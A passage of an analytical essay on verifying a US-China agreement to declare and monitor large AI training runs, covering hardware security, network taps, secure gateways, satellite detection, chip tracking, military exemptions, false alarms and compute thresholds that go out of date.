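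Daley uses a deliberately demanding case to examine how such monitoring might work. In this case, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that will use more than a set number of operations, and to let the other side monitor it. The agreement only reduces the chance that one country will be surprised by what the other has built, and neither has to stop training.

National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips. If it found a discrepancy, it would request a visit under managed access rules like those for chemical plants. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences would be.

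Daley does not assume that both governments would want this. A government that expects a small lead to become permanent gains from surprise, so it has no reason to give warning. The agreement would also need help from other countries that host large numbers of chips.

The European Union's AI Act applies extra obligations to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$. Researchers often count compute in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. If each H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the EU threshold in 29 days.

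*Verifying International Agreements on AI* splits checking such an agreement into four claims: that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the known clusters did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no large hidden clusters. A government that wanted to cheat would do so where checking was hardest, so strong evidence for three of the claims would not make up for weak evidence for the fourth.

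### Six layers of evidence

The same paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle support all four claims. The exposure column in the table below is partly inference.

| Layer | What it could detect | What it could expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip has computed | Models, data and code, if a rival breaks the security | A rival may not trust the chip's maker |
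| Network taps | Traffic that does not match the declared work | The content of the traffic, unless only hashes leave the site | Needs new equipment and careful installation |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | More activity than the declared work explains | The site's capacity, faults and working rhythm | Imprecise, and needs trusted computers to check the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation an employee knows about | Whatever else the employee knows | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
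| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Who does what, and anything staff let slip | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Anything the spies find | Other governments cannot easily check the evidence |

Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view, but they are hard to trust. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. A flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

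Sensors can be added to existing chips, but their errors grow with the size of the site. A 3% error at a data centre with 100,000 H100s amounts to 3,000 chips, which could reach the threshold in about three months. Sensors alone would therefore be too imprecise for the largest sites, where both countries do their most advanced training.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests paying informants, as the American financial regulator does, and offering asylum to their families. It notes that inspectors of chemical plants already have the right to interview staff.

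Six independent layers of monitoring would be very hard to defeat. Even if each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But a secret military project could weaken several layers at once. Its staff would be few and vetted, reporting to a foreign body would probably be a serious crime, and the building might be closed to taps and sensors. The other side could then have to rely mostly on its own intelligence, as it did before the agreement.

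### One request through a low-trust system

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes how the network-tap layer could work between rivals. Suppose the United States is monitoring a Chinese data centre. China has declared that one group of chips only answers users' questions and does no training. A user asks the model on those chips to summarise a shipping contract.

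1. The request reaches the chips, and the answer leaves, over a link with a network tap. The tap copies all the traffic on the link without separating this request from the rest.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in blocks and sends out only the hashes. A glass splitter gives both countries the same signal, so China can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. China keeps the original traffic and records which blocks belong to which piece of work.
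4. Weeks later, the United States chooses some hashes at random, including one that covers this request. It sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed evaluation environment inside the Chinese data centre.
5. China supplies the original traffic, the model and the settings it used.
6. At least three sets of computers check the traffic against the hash and rerun the model. China trusts one set, the United States trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
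7. The computers check that the chips were answering a question and not training a model. If all three sets agree that nothing is wrong, the environment releases only the hash that the United States chose.

Each check tells the United States whether one randomly chosen piece of work was what China said it was, without revealing the contract, the answer or the model. With 3,000 checks, the United States would have a 95% chance of finding a false record if one record in a thousand were false. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

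China fails the check if it cannot produce traffic that matches a hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, someone has to investigate whether the cause was a false declaration or a technical fault. Nothing leaves the environment if the three sets of computers produce different results.

The two countries share only simple parts, such as glass splitters, which either side can examine under a microscope, so they do not need a digital chip that both trust. Kowitt and colleagues built a circuit for comparing warheads on the same idea, but it had only one fixed task. The evaluation environment has to run large AI models, and an American computer inside it would handle Chinese secrets. Cankaya accepts that even a leak of a few bits could matter there. The environment might fit into three server racks, so guards could protect it far more strictly than the rest of the building.

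The design suits rules about how people use AI better than it suits Daley's agreement. During training, chips exchange most of their data with each other, and little has to cross the outer link until the run is over. To monitor training, the United States would need either taps on the much faster links inside the cluster or a way to show that the declared work had kept all the chips busy. Both methods need more research. Daley points out that discovering a run after the owner has finished and copied the model is informative but too late to serve as a warning.

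### A gateway that neither side has to trust

A tap that records traffic could still miss information carried by details it does not hash, such as the timing of a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to remove that information. The device would sit between a data centre and the outside world, send traffic on a fixed schedule, and replace arbitrary numbers in the addressing information with random ones.

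If either country supplied the random numbers alone, it could use them to carry a message. So each country commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. If China commits to 0110 and the United States to 1011, the gateway compares them digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ, giving 1101. Neither country can steer the result, and both can check that the gateway used it.

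Data centre owners could afford to store records of outgoing traffic. On a pessimistic estimate, the owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year. Ordinary hard drives with that capacity would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. More efficient record-keeping could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude.

The largest remaining gap is in the models' answers. A rerun that tolerates small rounding differences cannot account for every detail of an answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case this would leave room for 40 megabits a second of unexplained information at a site with 200,000 chips, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Reruns that reproduce every answer exactly would close most of the gap, and recent work suggests they are possible.

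Nobody has yet built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Most of the parts already exist, and stock exchanges and armed forces use similar equipment to record or filter traffic. The design depends on guards and sensors preventing any other connection to the building, which may be harder than making the gateway.

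### What is ready, and what could stay hidden

Ansari rates 20 monitoring and enforcement methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used which chips and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network activity with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody is disguising the workload. Meters built into chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, chip-making may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

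Governments would not have to wait that long if they accepted more intrusive methods. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. They also suggest limiting connection speeds between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside link that is fast enough for a model to answer questions and too slow for the group to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, so this is one of the few methods that might suit a secret site.

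Cankaya's design targets are for a complete system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to be ready for installation within months. Even if the system met these targets, it would cover only the data centres that inspectors knew about.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. The table lists their description of each data centre size alongside the time a centre of that size would need to perform $10^{25}$ operations.

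| H100-equivalents | What an observer might notice | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power and cooling equipment | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 9.5 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

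The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public satellite images. Its software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is possible to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult.

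Whether this limit is good enough depends on the threshold. At $10^{27}$ operations, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need nearly eight years to reach it, which the other side could probably accept. At $10^{25}$, the cluster would need only a month, so satellite monitoring would need support from sales records, informants and chip tracking.

Chip tracking is also incomplete. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, but nobody can currently show that.

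### Small models, shared centres and classified clusters

Daley's agreement would not reveal whether a drone waits for a human command. Training the image-recognition model ResNet18 on a standard collection of a million pictures takes roughly $10^{18}$ operations, one ten-millionth of the threshold, and a single H100 chip could do it in about an hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Compute monitoring is more relevant to the large general-purpose models that contractors build into planning, intelligence and command software.

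Military AI models often run in commercial data centres that also serve civilian customers. Random checks would sometimes select a defence ministry's request. The sealed environment would protect the request's content, but the accompanying records could still reveal military activity. If China gave the United States labels for its blocks of traffic, the labels might show how much of the work was military. Even without labels, a sudden rise in the number of hashes could suggest that officers were preparing an operation. Sending hashes at a constant rate, whether or not the chips were busy, would hide such changes.

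Clusters that only the armed forces or intelligence agencies use are harder to include. The table compares four ways to treat them.

| Treatment | What a rival would learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt all military sites | Nothing new | Any training run at those sites |
| Exempt a fixed number of chips | How much compute the armed forces may keep to themselves | Runs small enough for the exempt chips |
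| Inspect military sites under restrictions | Their location, size and some working patterns | Whatever the host may withhold |
| Limit and monitor only military compute | The size and growth of military computing | Military models trained in civilian centres |

Exempting military data centres completely would be the easiest option to negotiate, but it would defeat the agreement, because either government could carry out the training run that most worries the other at an exempt site. It would only have to hide the run's purpose.

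An exemption for a fixed number of chips would be safer. An army with 1,000 exempt H100s would have to run them continuously for more than nine months to reach $10^{25}$ operations. Inspectors would not have to enter the site if they could count all the other chips in the country. Scher and Thiergart warn that training across several small sites is becoming easier, so the limit would have to apply to a state's total and not to each site. But an allowance of 1,000 chips gives little assurance while a million are unaccounted for, so a thorough count would have to come first. Even then, the exemption might be credible only for chips made after tracking began.

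Restricted inspections could follow the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with sensitive equipment shrouded and inspectors limited to a narrow question. Inspectors might count chips and check the speed of the outside links without connecting to the computers. A classified cluster should have few outside links, so checking them would be easier. Host states would find the full evaluation environment much harder to accept, since a rival's computer would then process their military secrets.

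Inspectors would also have to know where the site was. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a rival could use declared locations as a list of targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where they kept nuclear weapons. That precedent is reassuring for large commercial centres, which are visible anyway, but less so for a cluster that helps to run a war. An enemy might gain a lot by destroying such a cluster early with conventional missiles, whereas an attack on nuclear bases risked nuclear retaliation.

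Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting and monitoring compute for military AI only, leaving civilian development alone. They argue that general limits on compute could harm innovation, privacy and competition. They also hypothesise that more compute is more closely linked to particular dangers in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning to test this.

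The hypothesis may hold for strategic planning, where larger models are probably more capable and more widely trusted. It is doubtful for autonomous weapons, since a small model can recognise a tank and a few lines of code can let it fire. The proposal also requires inspectors to distinguish military from civilian compute, which is hard because both use the same chips and contractors adapt commercial models. A state could train a general model in an unmonitored civilian centre and then give it to the army. Inspectors would also have to ask for the most access at the sites states most want to keep secret.

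An agreement meant only to give warning would probably work best by monitoring large commercial data centres, exempting a small, fixed amount of military compute, and reserving restricted inspections for discrepancies in the chip count. This would leave most weapons software outside the agreement, but compute monitoring could not verify that software anyway.

### How fear of spying feeds on itself

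Daley worries most that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose China fears that hourly power readings will show when its laboratories begin new experiments, so it offers weekly totals. American analysts can then no longer rule out a three-day run at a very large site. Opponents in Congress call the agreement unverifiable and demand hourly readings and visits. Chinese security officials take the demands as confirmation that the Americans want to spy, and offer less.

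Better analysis may not end this cycle, because it can also extract more unrelated secrets, as Vaynman warned. Daley suggests that a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and that records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and supply-chain data, these reports and records could indicate when a new model is due.

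The INF Treaty suggests that governments can get out of the cycle. Washington narrowed its inspection demands once officials considered having Soviet inspectors in America, and compute monitoring would also be mutual. But the INF negotiators could ask for less because inspectors could identify a banned missile by the length of one rocket stage, which would not change. No equally stable measurement exists for AI.

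Daley's remedy is filterability, which means that inspectors would get evidence of compliance and little else, and the inspected state could check this. In the bargaining model, filterability would reduce the harm from inspection without reducing the chance of detecting a violation. Daley wants a technical body to specify beforehand what each monitoring method can reveal and to limit how long anyone keeps the results.

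Cankaya's system would meet much of this standard because the owner keeps the original data, sees every message that leaves, and can recompute the hashes. The hashes still need testing, since Cankaya and colleagues estimate that someone with one specialised chip could guess a meaningful fragment shorter than about seven tokens from its hash within a month. Hashing much longer stretches of traffic together prevents this.

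Cankaya's and Daley's arguments support different answers on how long to keep records. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old traffic with newer software, so that a cheater would have to fear methods that do not exist yet. But this would also keep an honest state's secrets at risk for years, since each new screening program might reveal something the old one did not. The two governments could agree on a date after which the owner may delete its data, and require both to approve any new program. A date early enough to reassure military users would also weaken the deterrent.

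Filterability can remove avoidable leaks, though Daley admits that it cannot control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Removing those leaks would make it harder for officials to reject monitoring over dangers that engineers could have fixed, but it will not persuade a government that objects to revealing even the agreed answer.

### False alarms

Innocent faults could restart the cycle even if the system leaked nothing. Cankaya expects automatic screening of millions of pieces of work a day. If one check in a million went wrong, a million checks a day would produce 365 false alarms a year. The cause might be a software bug or a stray particle that flipped one bit in a chip's memory. Breakdowns would add to the confusion, since Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 96 chips a day would fail unexpectedly at a site with 200,000.

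The agreement would soon collapse if every fault were treated as cheating, but a cheater could blame a fault for any violation if that excuse were always accepted. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical faults beforehand. For faults that still need investigating, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out steps that begin with a request for clarification and may lead to a focused investigation, closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown. At a military site, each of those steps would require more access than the owner originally accepted. The owner needs to know before signing how much more access inspectors could gain because of an innocent fault.

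Good estimates of error rates would help keep demands for monitoring reasonable, but few exist. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings wrongly suggest that a data centre is training AI. Daley proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test possible ways to cheat, keep the details secret, and publish its conclusions with their uncertainty. Politicians would then have to justify new demands with tested evidence. Opponents could still attack the panel, but they would find it harder to present every imaginable violation as likely.

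### Thresholds that go out of date

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving about every eight months, as it did for language models until 2023, a model that needs $10^{25}$ operations today would need an eighth as many in two years. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which is hard to tell from a supermarket in satellite images, could then train it in 36 days instead of nine and a half months.

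Limits on large training runs would do little to slow this progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so developers still need big clusters to find out which ones work at scale. Monitors have the best chance of detecting this final stage.

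Models can also improve without a large new training run, for example by using more computation for each answer. Daley therefore describes compute as a warning sign that is practical to monitor for now, not as a measure of capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly expects that states could not prevent violations indefinitely. Monitoring would give them time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others could build equivalent ones.

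The two governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, but each reduction would bring smaller sites under the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. The smaller ones are harder to find and probably include many more military sites. Better algorithms could also make an exemption for 1,000 military chips, harmless at the start, sufficient for a dangerous run. An agreement that lasted two or three years, with the threshold and exemption reset at each renewal, would be easier to keep effective than a permanent one. However, each renewal would give opponents another chance to end it.
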